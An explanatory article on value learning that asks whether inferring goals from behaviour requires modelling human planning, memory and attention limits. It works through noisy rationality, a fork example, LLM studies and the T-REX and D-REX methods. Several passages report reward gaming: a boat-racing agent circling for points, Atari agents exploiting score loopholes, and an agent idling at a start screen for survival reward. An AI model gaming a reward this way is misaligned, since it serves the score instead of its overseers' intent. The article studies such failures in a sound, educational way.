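# Whether value learners must model human cognitive limits to exceed human performance

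## What does it mean to infer someone's goals from what they do?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence, chiefly their behaviour, and then acts on what it has inferred. This approach, called value learning, appeals to researchers because goals that engineers write by hand tend to go wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible, and which could keep spilling dirt to pick it up again. It also describes a real system for playing a boat-racing game that learned to drive in circles for points and never finished the race.

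People often infer each other's goals from behaviour. Someone who sees a stranger patting their pockets at a front door concludes that the stranger wants to get in and cannot find the key. Very young children seem to do the same. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, cite evidence that 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans they have just seen fail.

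But the stranger at the door has not got what they want, and this is common. People plan only a few moves ahead, and they forget and overlook things, so their behaviour is an imperfect record of their goals. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a value learner needs an explicit account of human cognitive limits before it can do better than people. One argument that it does is that a learner that treats behaviour as close to optimal can at best match the people it learns from.

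### Reward functions, policies and planners

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a person driving a car. A situation is the car's location and orientation. In each situation the driver can act on the wheel and pedals, and the physics of the car determines the next situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a complete description of how this person drives is a policy. A reward function scores situations or actions by how much the person wants them, so arriving scores well and hitting a wall scores very badly.

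Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean the procedure by which a person turns goals into actions. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π, and p includes all of the person's skill and biases. A chess novice and a grandmaster may have the same reward function, since both want to win, but they play differently because their planners differ.

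Reinforcement learning is the standard method for training a system to find a good policy when the reward function is known. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The modern statement of the problem comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they took it up because they thought reinforcement learning might describe how humans and animals learn, and because they wanted reward functions for building agents that behave well in a given domain.

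The problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. A learner therefore has to bring an assumption about the planner with it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe the usual procedure as inverting a model of decision-making. The learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each. For every candidate it asks how likely the observed behaviour would be if the person had those goals and used the assumed planner. It then raises the probability of the candidates that make the behaviour likely and lowers the rest, following Bayes' rule:

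P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The first term on the right depends on the planner. If we change the assumption about how people turn goals into actions, the same behaviour supports different conclusions about what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention several reasons to infer a person's reward function rather than copy their behaviour: a reward function carries over better to new surroundings, people can interpret it more easily, and it leaves room for a system to outperform the person. For example, a copy of someone's driving in their home town is of little use in another town, but the goal of arriving soon without hitting anything still applies there.

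A learner can infer goals from more than full demonstrations. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the learner can take the choice as evidence that the person thought stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

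### Noisy rationality

A learner could assume that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip would be impossible to explain. The usual remedy is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with value. For a choice among several options,

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

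When the options are whole routes or plans, the value of each is the total reward along it. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably a person chooses the better option, with higher values meaning more reliable choices. Suppose one option is worth 3 to a person and another is worth 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and so chooses the better option half the time. At β = 1 they choose it about 88% of the time, and at β = 3 about 99.8%. As β grows without limit, the person approaches a perfect optimiser.

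Only the difference between values matters, so options worth 103 and 101 would give the same percentages. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so choices alone cannot distinguish a reliable person with mild preferences from an unreliable one with strong preferences. Estimating β therefore requires some known rewards for calibration, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The survey also notes that the common form of the model omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

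The formula is popular for good reasons. Psychologists and economists used it before AI researchers did, and it needs only one number, β, to describe a person's fallibility. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a "satisficing" agent, which settles for a result within some margin of the best. If that margin is all one knows about the agent, the formula gives the distribution that adds no further assumptions, and a wider margin means a lower β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard model of human choice, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a system learns a reward function from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. RLHF usually uses the same β for all the feedback, and the paper proposes varying it with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

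As an alternative to this model, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, which are common in marketing research. In these, the value a person places on each option varies randomly, and the person picks whichever option has the highest value at that moment.

Noisy rationality also doesn't explain where mistakes come from. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the formula to a person who is still finding out what they like, and has to assume separately that the person's estimates improve over time, because the formula doesn't model learning. It doesn't model planning, memory or attention either.

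### How a cognitive limit differs from noise

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Most people would bet on A for the fifth day. Noisy rationality, given the known goal of getting to the office, still predicts B with high confidence. It treats each choice as an independent draw that depends only on the present situation, so the previous four days don't change the prediction.

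Laidlaw and Dragan attribute this kind of consistency to several possible causes, including habits of movement, stable biases and bounded computation. They model it by applying the exponential formula to whole policies, so seeing someone take route A raises the predicted odds that they will take it again. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, this method predicted real players far better than ordinary noisy rationality did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate a large amount of human play. It captures the repetition but does not explain it, and it still assumes that people are fairly close to optimal.

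A computational limit is one such reason. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Agent Design Space*, defines the planning horizon as how far ahead an agent looks when it decides what to do. A dog comes when called because a reward follows soon, and it plausibly never acts to get something months away. People do, but their horizon is also limited and can be short in a complicated situation.

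Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model this by giving a simulated person a search budget, which caps how many possible future situations the person examines before acting. When the budget runs out, the person carries out the most promising partial plan found so far, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The size of the budget varies at random each time the person plans. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an account of the same work for general readers, gives the everyday example of someone who realises only on reaching the refrigerator that opening it will take two free hands.

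Memory and attention also fail in systematic ways. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who repeatedly forgets their login passwords and has to reset them. In Critch and Krueger's example, a company ends a long email to a chief executive by asking to become her client. She is having a busy week, misses the last line, and replies "Thanks for the update." Her assistant knows that she wants the client and that she probably stopped reading, and asks her to look again.

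The assistant is using a limits model, an explicit account of how bounded planning, memory or attention makes a person fall short of their goals. Critch and Krueger argue that inferring preferences requires something like this, because the learner would otherwise mistake some failures caused by limited cognition for things the person wanted. Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational*, go further and treat much apparently irrational behaviour as a rational response to cognitive bounds and mistaken beliefs.

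An error of this sort differs from noise in two ways. First, it recurs in the same situation, every time if the limit is fixed and most of the time if the limit varies, as the search budget does. Second, its frequency doesn't depend on how bad the mistake is, whereas under the exponential formula worse mistakes are rarer. A person who never works out the consequences of an action does not become more careful when those consequences are large.

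The gap may be narrower in practice than this suggests. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-rational model can approximate many known systematic biases once the learner estimates β from data, and that the most harmful error is to set β too high. But a lower β describes the person as less reliable everywhere, including in situations they handle well.

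### Three ways to do better than people

"Exceeding human performance" can mean quite different things, and the dispute over limits does not touch them all equally.

The simplest way for a system to exceed human performance is to carry out a known goal faster or more precisely, as when it parks a car in a tighter space than its owner could manage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another, people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough.

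A system might also reach a goal that people try and fail to reach. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test cases, a player in a puzzle wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The player uses the first key on a door that brings the gem closer, without realising that they need to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. A helper who understood the goal would fetch those keys, and the player would presumably recognise the result as what they wanted.

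Finally, a system might choose what a person would choose after thinking for longer. *Myopia and Discounting* presents an economic model of how this could differ from what the person chooses now. In the model, people imagine the future piece by piece, which takes mental effort, and their picture gets more accurate the more pieces they use. People with more experience of the matter, or more time to think, discount later rewards less, and people under mental load discount them more. If the model is right, some of what looks like impatience is unfinished thinking, though a person who has thought it through may still prefer the smaller reward today. This kind of improvement is also much harder to check than the gem puzzle, since nobody has yet done the extra thinking that would settle what the person would say.

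The dispute is mainly about missed goals and longer reflection, because behaviour already indicates the goal when only the execution is poor. Christiano worries about decisions such as how to design a city, run a company or set policy. People cannot see all the consequences of these decisions, and the hope is that AI systems will decide better than the available experts.

### The fork

We can compare the competing assumptions numerically with a small example. A person stands at a fork in a path. A prize worth 3 to them is one step to the left, and a prize worth either 10 or 1 to them is four steps to the right. A value learner knows the layout and the worth of the left prize, and its prior gives equal probability to the two possible values of the right prize.

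The person chooses with β = 1 and ignores anything more than two steps ahead, a simplification that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also attribute to earlier models of short-sighted agents. A prize within two steps counts at its full value, whatever its distance.

At the first fork the person sees 3 on the left and 0 on the right. The probability of going left is exp(3) ÷ (exp(3) + exp(0)), or 20.09 ÷ 21.09, which is 0.953. This calculation leaves out the value of the far prize, so someone who would love to have it goes left just as often as someone who barely cares. The person who would love it therefore chooses wrongly on nearly every visit.

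A second fork has the same prize one step to the left, but the uncertain prize is only two steps to the right. Here the person can see the uncertain prize, and their choice depends on how much they value it.

| | Probability of going left if the uncertain prize is worth 10 | Probability of going left if it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First fork (uncertain prize four steps away) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
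| Second fork (uncertain prize two steps away) | 0.001 | 0.881 |

A person who could see the whole path would behave at the first fork as the short-sighted person does at the second. They would want the prize worth 10 but still turn left by accident about once in 1,100 visits.

Raising β does not help the short-sighted person, who at β = 3 would turn left at the first fork with probability 0.9999. They get better at choosing among the things they can see, but they still can't see the far prize. No value of β makes a far-sighted person choose like a short-sighted one either. Under noisy rationality, someone who can see the whole path and the prize worth 10 at its end turns left at most half the time, which happens when β = 0 and they choose at random.

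## Why would a learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour only match people?

The argument that such a learner can at best match people comes mainly from Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which he wrote for his blog on AI control in 2015. By early November 2018, it was also on the AI Alignment Forum, in a sequence of essays on value learning that Rohin Shah compiled.

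Christiano likes the general approach of watching what a user says and does, inferring their preferences and then helping. But he doubts its assumption that we can treat a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values they imperfectly pursue. To isolate that assumption, he removes every practical obstacle by supposing that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the "easy" problem of the title, and he considered it wide open.

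In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah calls the goal ambitious value learning. It means using human behaviour to learn an explicit function that captures what people care about, so that a system better than people at optimising it can do better for them than they could do themselves. He contrasts this with the large part of IRL research that aims to imitate people, which could at best match human performance. Like Christiano, he allows hopelessly impractical methods, such as placing a person in a simulated world with false memories to see what they do. Neither is therefore worried about a shortage of data, and if the argument is right, watching people for longer would not help.

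A more accurate model of behaviour is usually a better one, and that is fine for a system that only has to emulate people. But Christiano points out that perfect accuracy "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". If IRL can offer anything more, it has to come from the model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of their behaviour the system should keep and which it should drop. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". The learner's data is only the behaviour p(R) that a planner p produces from a reward R. To recover R, the learner has to undo p, and if it assumes that p is perfect, it makes no correction for the person's mistakes.

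How far this limits a learner depends on what it assumes. It may simply copy the person, assume that the person chooses perfectly, or allow for random slips.

### Copying the person

Suppose a system predicts a person perfectly and does whatever it predicts they would do. At the first fork it turns left with probability 0.953, just as the short-sighted person does. If the far prize is worth 10, both average about 3.33 per visit, while someone who always turned right would get 10. Training does not push the system towards the better choice, because the system is trained to agree with the person and would score worse if it turned right more often.

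A copy can still be useful because it may be faster or cheaper than the original, and Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that emulate experts. A copy could also improve on the person by always making their most frequent choice, instead of reproducing how often they make each one. At the second fork, a person who values the uncertain prize at 1 goes right by mistake about 12% of the time, and this rule would remove those mistakes. But the rule assumes that people's most frequent choice is their best one, which is itself a simple theory of mistakes. That theory is false at the first fork when the prize is worth 10.

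### Assuming exact optimality

A learner that assumes exact optimality looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is the best possible. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under a reward function R. If the person's policy is π<sub>H</sub>, the learner accepts a reward function R only if

V(π<sub>H</sub>, R) ≥ V(π, R) for every policy π.

The learner then looks for the policy that earns the most under the same R, but the condition guarantees that no policy earns more than the person's own. The learner therefore finds nothing to improve wherever it has data, however much computing power it has. This follows from the definition, so it holds whether or not the person was choosing well.

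After seeing a person turn left once at the first fork, this learner lowers its probability that the far prize is worth 10 from 50% to zero, because someone who chose perfectly would never take 3 over 10. The learner then goes left from then on.

The short-sighted person also turns right at the first fork on about one visit in 21. After one such turn, the learner rules out a far prize worth 1 too, which leaves it with no candidates. Noisy rationality avoids this problem.

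### Assuming noisy rationality

A noisy-rational learner expects some mistakes, so it can do better than the person it watches. Suppose the uncertain prize at the second fork really is worth 1. The person goes left 88% of the time and earns about 2.76 on average. The learner infers from those left turns that the prize is probably worth less than 3, treats the occasional right turn as a slip, and goes left every time, earning 3, a small improvement. Noisy rationality is itself an error model, and it lets the learner avoid the kind of error it describes.

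The learner runs into trouble at the first fork if the far prize is worth 10. Let it assume, like most such learners, that the person can see the whole path, and let it use β = 1, which is the correct value for this person. It watches the person turn left once. A far-sighted person would do that with probability 0.0009 if the prize were worth 10, and with probability 0.881 if it were worth 1. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

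P(worth 10 | left) = 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.881) ≈ 0.001.

One left turn has cut the learner's probability that the person prefers the far prize from 50% to 0.1%. But the person didn't plan far enough ahead to see that prize, so the learner has mistaken a limit on planning for strong evidence about preferences.

The learner then watches the same person at the second fork, where they can see the same prize and go right. A right turn is about 8.4 times as likely if the prize is worth 10 as if it is worth 1, so two right turns multiply the odds that it is worth 10 by about 70. The earlier left turn had divided those odds by about 967, so the probability recovers only to 7%. Going right has the higher expected value only if the probability is above 22%, because the learner is choosing between a certain 3 and a gamble on 10 or 1.

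| What the learner has seen so far | Probability that the prize is worth 10 | Expected worth of going right | Where the learner goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5.5 | Right |
| One left turn at the first fork | 0.1% | 1.01 | Left |
| The same, then one right turn at the second fork | 0.9% | 1.08 | Left |
| The same, then two right turns at the second fork | 7% | 1.61 | Left |
| The same, then three right turns at the second fork | 38% | 4.41 | Right |

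Before it had watched anyone, the learner would have gone right and collected the 10, so watching the person made it worse. At the first fork it even earns slightly less than the person, 3 per visit against 3.33, because the person sometimes gets the better prize by accident and the learner never does.

A third right turn at the second fork corrects the learner's estimate, but the next left turn at the first fork takes the probability that the prize is worth 10 back below 0.1%. If the person passes both forks equally often, the evidence increasingly favours the wrong value. The probability that the prize is worth 10 is 0.9% after one typical visit to each fork and under 0.01% after two. The learner would drift towards the truth only if the person visited the second fork more than three times as often as the first.

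Assuming a less reliable person slows the learner down without changing its direction. For any β above zero, a left turn at one fork and a right turn at the other together favour the prize being worth 1 rather than 10, because someone who goes back and forth between two prizes presumably values them about equally, and 1 is closer to 3 than 10 is. A learner that also estimates β from these visits does better. It sees the person go each way about half the time and concludes that they choose almost at random. But it then learns very little about the prize, and it ignores the choices at the second fork, which were highly informative.

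Christiano objects that existing error models are very simple, ranging from noise in the observations to choices randomised with a bias towards better actions. He says that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. The claim that a learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour can only match people is a little too strong, since a noisy-rational learner can beat them by avoiding random slips. But it writes a person's systematic mistakes into the reward function, and then repeats those mistakes more reliably than the person did.

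### Where the claim needs qualifying

The result for exact optimality shows only that the learner cannot improve on the person according to the reward function it has inferred. Several policies can be optimal under that function, and the learner may choose a different one from the person's. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the person does and gives the learner no guidance. Similarly, the left and right turns at the first fork can both be optimal only if the two prizes are worth exactly the same, which leaves the learner no reason to prefer either path. Its choice could be better or worse than the person's by the person's real preferences, so a tie removes the guarantee that the learner will match the person without giving it a reliable way to do better.

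New surroundings matter more, because "nothing to improve" applies to situations where the learner has data, and elsewhere a reward function can call for actions that the person would never have found. Suppose the learner watches the person only at the second fork. It assigns an 89% probability to the prize being worth 10 after seeing one right turn, and 98.6% after two. At the first fork, it then goes right, where the person would nearly always go left. The learner does much better than the person even though it does not model people's short-sightedness. There is also a theorem on when a learner can surpass its demonstrator.

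The same transfer can also do harm. A learner that has seen one mistaken left turn at the first fork will go left at the second fork too, where the person can now see a prize worth 10 and would go right 99.9% of the time.

The result therefore depends heavily on which behaviour the learner learns from. In this example, telling it to ignore the first fork would be enough. But we would do that because we know the person can't see that far, so we would have supplied the model of the person's limits ourselves.

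But a model of mistakes need not describe human thinking in detail. In the discussion under Shah's essay, a commenter suggested first finding out how a person wants their life to go while they work out their values, then learning the values only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this also contains a mistake model, which assumes that anything people do could be mistaken except what they say about how they want their life to go. He thought it was better than most such models and could work, but noted that it hard-codes an assumption about people that could be wrong. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah answered that the learner might still get close enough to the truth for things to go very well.

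This weakens the step from saying that the learner needs an error model to saying that it needs an account of planning, memory and attention. Christiano's argument supports the first claim. He also thought that specifying how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is unlikely to be easier than completely modelling their behaviour, and that a learner cannot use accuracy alone to identify bad decisions. If he is right, a crude error model that holds in the situations that matter may be the best anyone can get.

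### What language models assume about people

Developers don't write an assumption about human planners into a large language model, but a model that helps people has to interpret their behaviour somehow. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines what these models assume. The paper was first released in June 2024, and the models it studies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from around then.

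In the first experiment, researchers asked models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 problems involving gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The predictions correlated moderately with the real choices, at about 0.61. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people do.

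Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with expected value, and they matched people less well than its predictions with such reasoning. The researchers fitted 18 behavioural models to similar answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the best fit suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. So the models assumed people were rational when they reasoned at length, and this tendency was generally stronger in the more capable models.

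The second experiment is closer to value learning. A model saw pairs of decisions in which someone had picked one bundle of items over others, and judged which decision was better evidence that the person liked a particular item. For instance, choosing one candy over two others shows a stronger preference than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. Liu and colleagues compared the model's rankings with those of a noisy-rational learner using Bayes' rule, the same kind of learner as in the fork example. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of up to 0.95 with that learner's, and 0.97 with those people gave in an earlier psychology experiment, since people also interpret each other as close to rational. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlations with the rational learner dropped to about 0.7.

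Taking the safer gamble can be a preference rather than a mistake, so a model that assumes everyone maximises expected value may be wrong about what people want as well as how well they choose. The evidence is limited because the tasks are abstract and Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles. Earlier research suggests that people also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are.

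Newer evidence on what models expect of others comes from a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, say two thirds, wins. If everyone reasons the game through, they all pick 0, but real players mostly don't. In the first well-known experiment, nobody picked 0 and only 6% picked a number below 10. A good player therefore has to judge how far the others will reason. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 16 versions of the game and found that they tended to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". But a model's low number could partly reflect its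 own approach to the game rather than what it expects of others. The models also failed to identify the best strategy in the two-player version, where 0 can never do worse than any other number.

Most of the recent work measures what models choose for themselves, which is weaker evidence about how they interpret people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14, although the gambles were of a kind that brings out human departures from maximising expected payoff. Conversational models were below 0.5, and they weren't much like people either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models gave similar answers when they predicted a person's choice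 and when they made the choice themselves. If that still holds, the shift to reasoning models has probably strengthened the assumption that people are rational, but testing this directly would require having the newer models predict people's choices.

Other results complicate the picture of the over-rational model. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after cues that put people in an indulgent mood, such as having earned a small treat, as after cues about practical needs. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. But only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed the change that an economic theory of human choice predicts, which is less weight on price and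 more on quality. A model can apparently show human-like inconsistency without sharing the process that produces it in people, which would make its own biases a poor substitute for a model of human biases.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports errors in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that resemble those of the simpler learners above. The researchers told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. Anyone would take 12 over 11, so this preference is almost no evidence of which currency people like. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, much as the far-sighted learner read a preference into a left turn that carried no information about the far prize. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.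 The models' own choices were loss-averse even when a paper explicitly described this as a bias, and the stronger the loss aversion the paper reported, the more loss-averse their choices were.

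## Can a learner outperform people without modelling their limits?

A learner can outperform people without modelling their limits if it has some other source of information about what counts as doing well. Christiano argues that a learner needs a way to decide which parts of a person's behaviour to keep and which to drop. A model of how people plan or forget is one way, but a learner could also use a ranking of attempts, advance knowledge of which outcomes are good, the behaviour of many people who make different mistakes, or a test that recognises success. Researchers have tried all of these, and each works in some conditions and fails in others.

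### A guarantee of beating the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a sufficient condition for a learner to do better than the person or system it watches, called the demonstrator. The learner estimates a reward function from the demonstrations, finds a policy that does well under that estimate, and is then certain to beat the demonstrator if

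J(π\*, R\*) − J(D, R\*) > ε<sub>Φ</sub> + 2‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> ÷ (1 − γ).

The symbols mean the following:

- R\* is the true reward function, and π\* is the best possible policy under it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ<sup>t</sup> times its value.
- J(π\*, R\*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns on average, and J(D, R\*) is the average total over the demonstrations. The left side is therefore the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible performance.
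- ε is the error in the learner's estimate of the reward function, and ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the size of that error in the situation where it is largest.
- ε<sub>Φ</sub> measures how differently the learner's policy and the best policy behave. The estimated reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as speed or distance from a wall, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. We total each feature along the way, with discounting, for both policies, and ε<sub>Φ</sub> is the largest gap in any one feature.

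Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward estimate is never wrong by more than 0.05, and ε<sub>Φ</sub> = 0.5. The second term is then 2 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the learner is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds 1.5. If no step can earn more than about 1, the maximum total reward is about 10, and a shortfall of 1.5 is about 15% of that.

The proof bounds how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. Under the estimated reward function, the learner's policy trails the best policy by at most ε<sub>Φ</sub>, because the weights add up to no more than 1. The estimate can also undervalue the best policy by up to ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> at every step and overvalue the learner's policy by the same amount. The discounted sum of these errors is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times their per-step limit, which gives the second term. A demonstrator who falls short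 by more than the two terms together therefore does worse than the learner.

The theorem does not model the demonstrator's thinking, and a worse demonstrator is easier to beat. But it takes the accuracy of the reward estimate as given. This matters for the noisy-rational learner at the first fork. After one left turn, it estimates the far prize at about 1 when the true value is 10. Dividing all the values by 10 to satisfy the condition on the weights makes the error 0.9 and the second term at least 1.8. The person's shortfall is only 0.67, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will outperform the person, and this learner earns slightly less.

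The learner may still outperform people when the condition fails, since the bound is loose. Nobody can check the condition in advance, because that would require knowing the true reward function. The theorem compares the learner's performance with a person's at the same task. It doesn't cover how much a system gains by acting on its own estimate instead of following a person's instructions, which is sometimes called its autonomy advantage.

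Since behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function, the practical problem is where the extra information comes from.

### Ranking the attempts

One answer is to have someone rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. It works as follows:

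1. Collect a small number of attempts at a task, all of which may be poor, and rank them from worst to best.
2. Cut short clips from pairs of attempts and label each pair by which attempt ranked higher.
3. Train a neural network that assigns a reward to each situation, so that the rewards along the higher-ranked clip add up to more than those along the lower-ranked clip.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much as possible from the trained network.

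Step 3 uses the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 and each clip's total reward as its value. T-REX applies the formula to the ranking, whereas standard IRL would apply it to the play. The method therefore assumes that whoever ranks the attempts is fairly reliable, without assuming anything about how the attempts were produced.

That would solve the problem at the first fork, provided the person ranks finished walks. Someone who has walked both ways has seen both prizes, like the person at the second fork, so ranking the walk to the right higher once is as informative as turning right once at the second fork. The person's left turns on nearly every other visit don't matter, because T-REX doesn't treat how often someone takes an action as evidence that the action is good.

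Rankings also narrow the candidate reward functions quickly. The later paper by Brown and colleagues shows, under simplifying assumptions, that each randomly chosen comparison halves the set of wrong candidates, so ten comparisons remove about 99.9% of them. They note that nobody can draw such random comparisons in practice. But even one strict ranking excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere.

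Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots and on eight Atari games, with 12 ranked attempts per game. T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that attempt's score in four. In Hero, it scored 0, while the best attempt scored 13,235.

The demonstrations in these tests came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents and were ranked by true score. A smaller test used games played by human novices, ranked the same way. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 points against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It lost in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 against 2,600. Brown and colleagues note that the two games it lost, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives. Such games require planning, which is one of the things that people's limits affect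 most, but five games are too few to show that this is why T-REX lost.

One of the robot tests shows what kind of improvement to expect. A simulated running robot could only crawl in its earliest attempts. From these, T-REX learned a similar crawl that covered nearly four times the distance of the best attempt, by picking up what made some attempts better than others and doing more of it. An agent trained on the true reward went about four times as far as T-REX did. T-REX learned a near-optimal gait only when the ranked attempts included much better ones.

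### Making the rankings automatically

Ranking takes effort, and some collections of demonstrations have no rankings. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, or D-REX, which produces its own:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy many times, replacing some share of its actions with random ones. For the Atari games the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each.
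3. Rank the runs by how much randomness they contain, with the least random at the top.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking, and then reinforcement learning as before.

Adding random actions usually makes play worse, so ranking less random play higher should usually be right. Anything that becomes rarer as the randomness increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

In 2019, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, two with simulated robots and seven with Atari games, although its paper reports only the best of three training runs for each task. The demonstrators were again partly trained agents, not people. The table below shows the Atari results for both methods. Each method had its own demonstrations, so the scores are comparable only within a method.

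| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

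The Q\*bert scores are the most impressive but also the least informative, because D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points and T-REX found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. An agent whose only reward was one point for every moment it stayed alive also scored about 17,000. Excluding Q\*bert, D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration was 39% across the other Atari games.

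D-REX also needed some help. Its learned reward function often gave a small reward just for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added a few runs in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some domain knowledge, namely that doing nothing is usually worse than trying.

When the person has cognitive limits, the bigger problem is D-REX's assumption that randomness makes performance worse. If the far prize at the first fork is worth 10, a copy of the short-sighted person turns right, towards it, on about 5% of visits. That rises to 27% when half the copy's choices are random and 50% when all of them are. D-REX would rank the fully random copy last, learn to avoid the far prize, and always turn left. But the fully random copy earns 6.5 per visit on average, nearly twice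 the person's 3.33.

Brown and colleagues require the demonstrations to be better than random behaviour, and at this fork they aren't. Most people's behaviour would pass that test as a whole, but it may still be worse than random at particular points, where a planning limit pushes them the wrong way every time. The argument that more randomness means more mistakes depends on the copy having the same chance of choosing the best action in every situation, and a cognitive limit violates that assumption. D-REX removes mistakes that resemble noise, but it may rank a systematic mistake above the correct choice.

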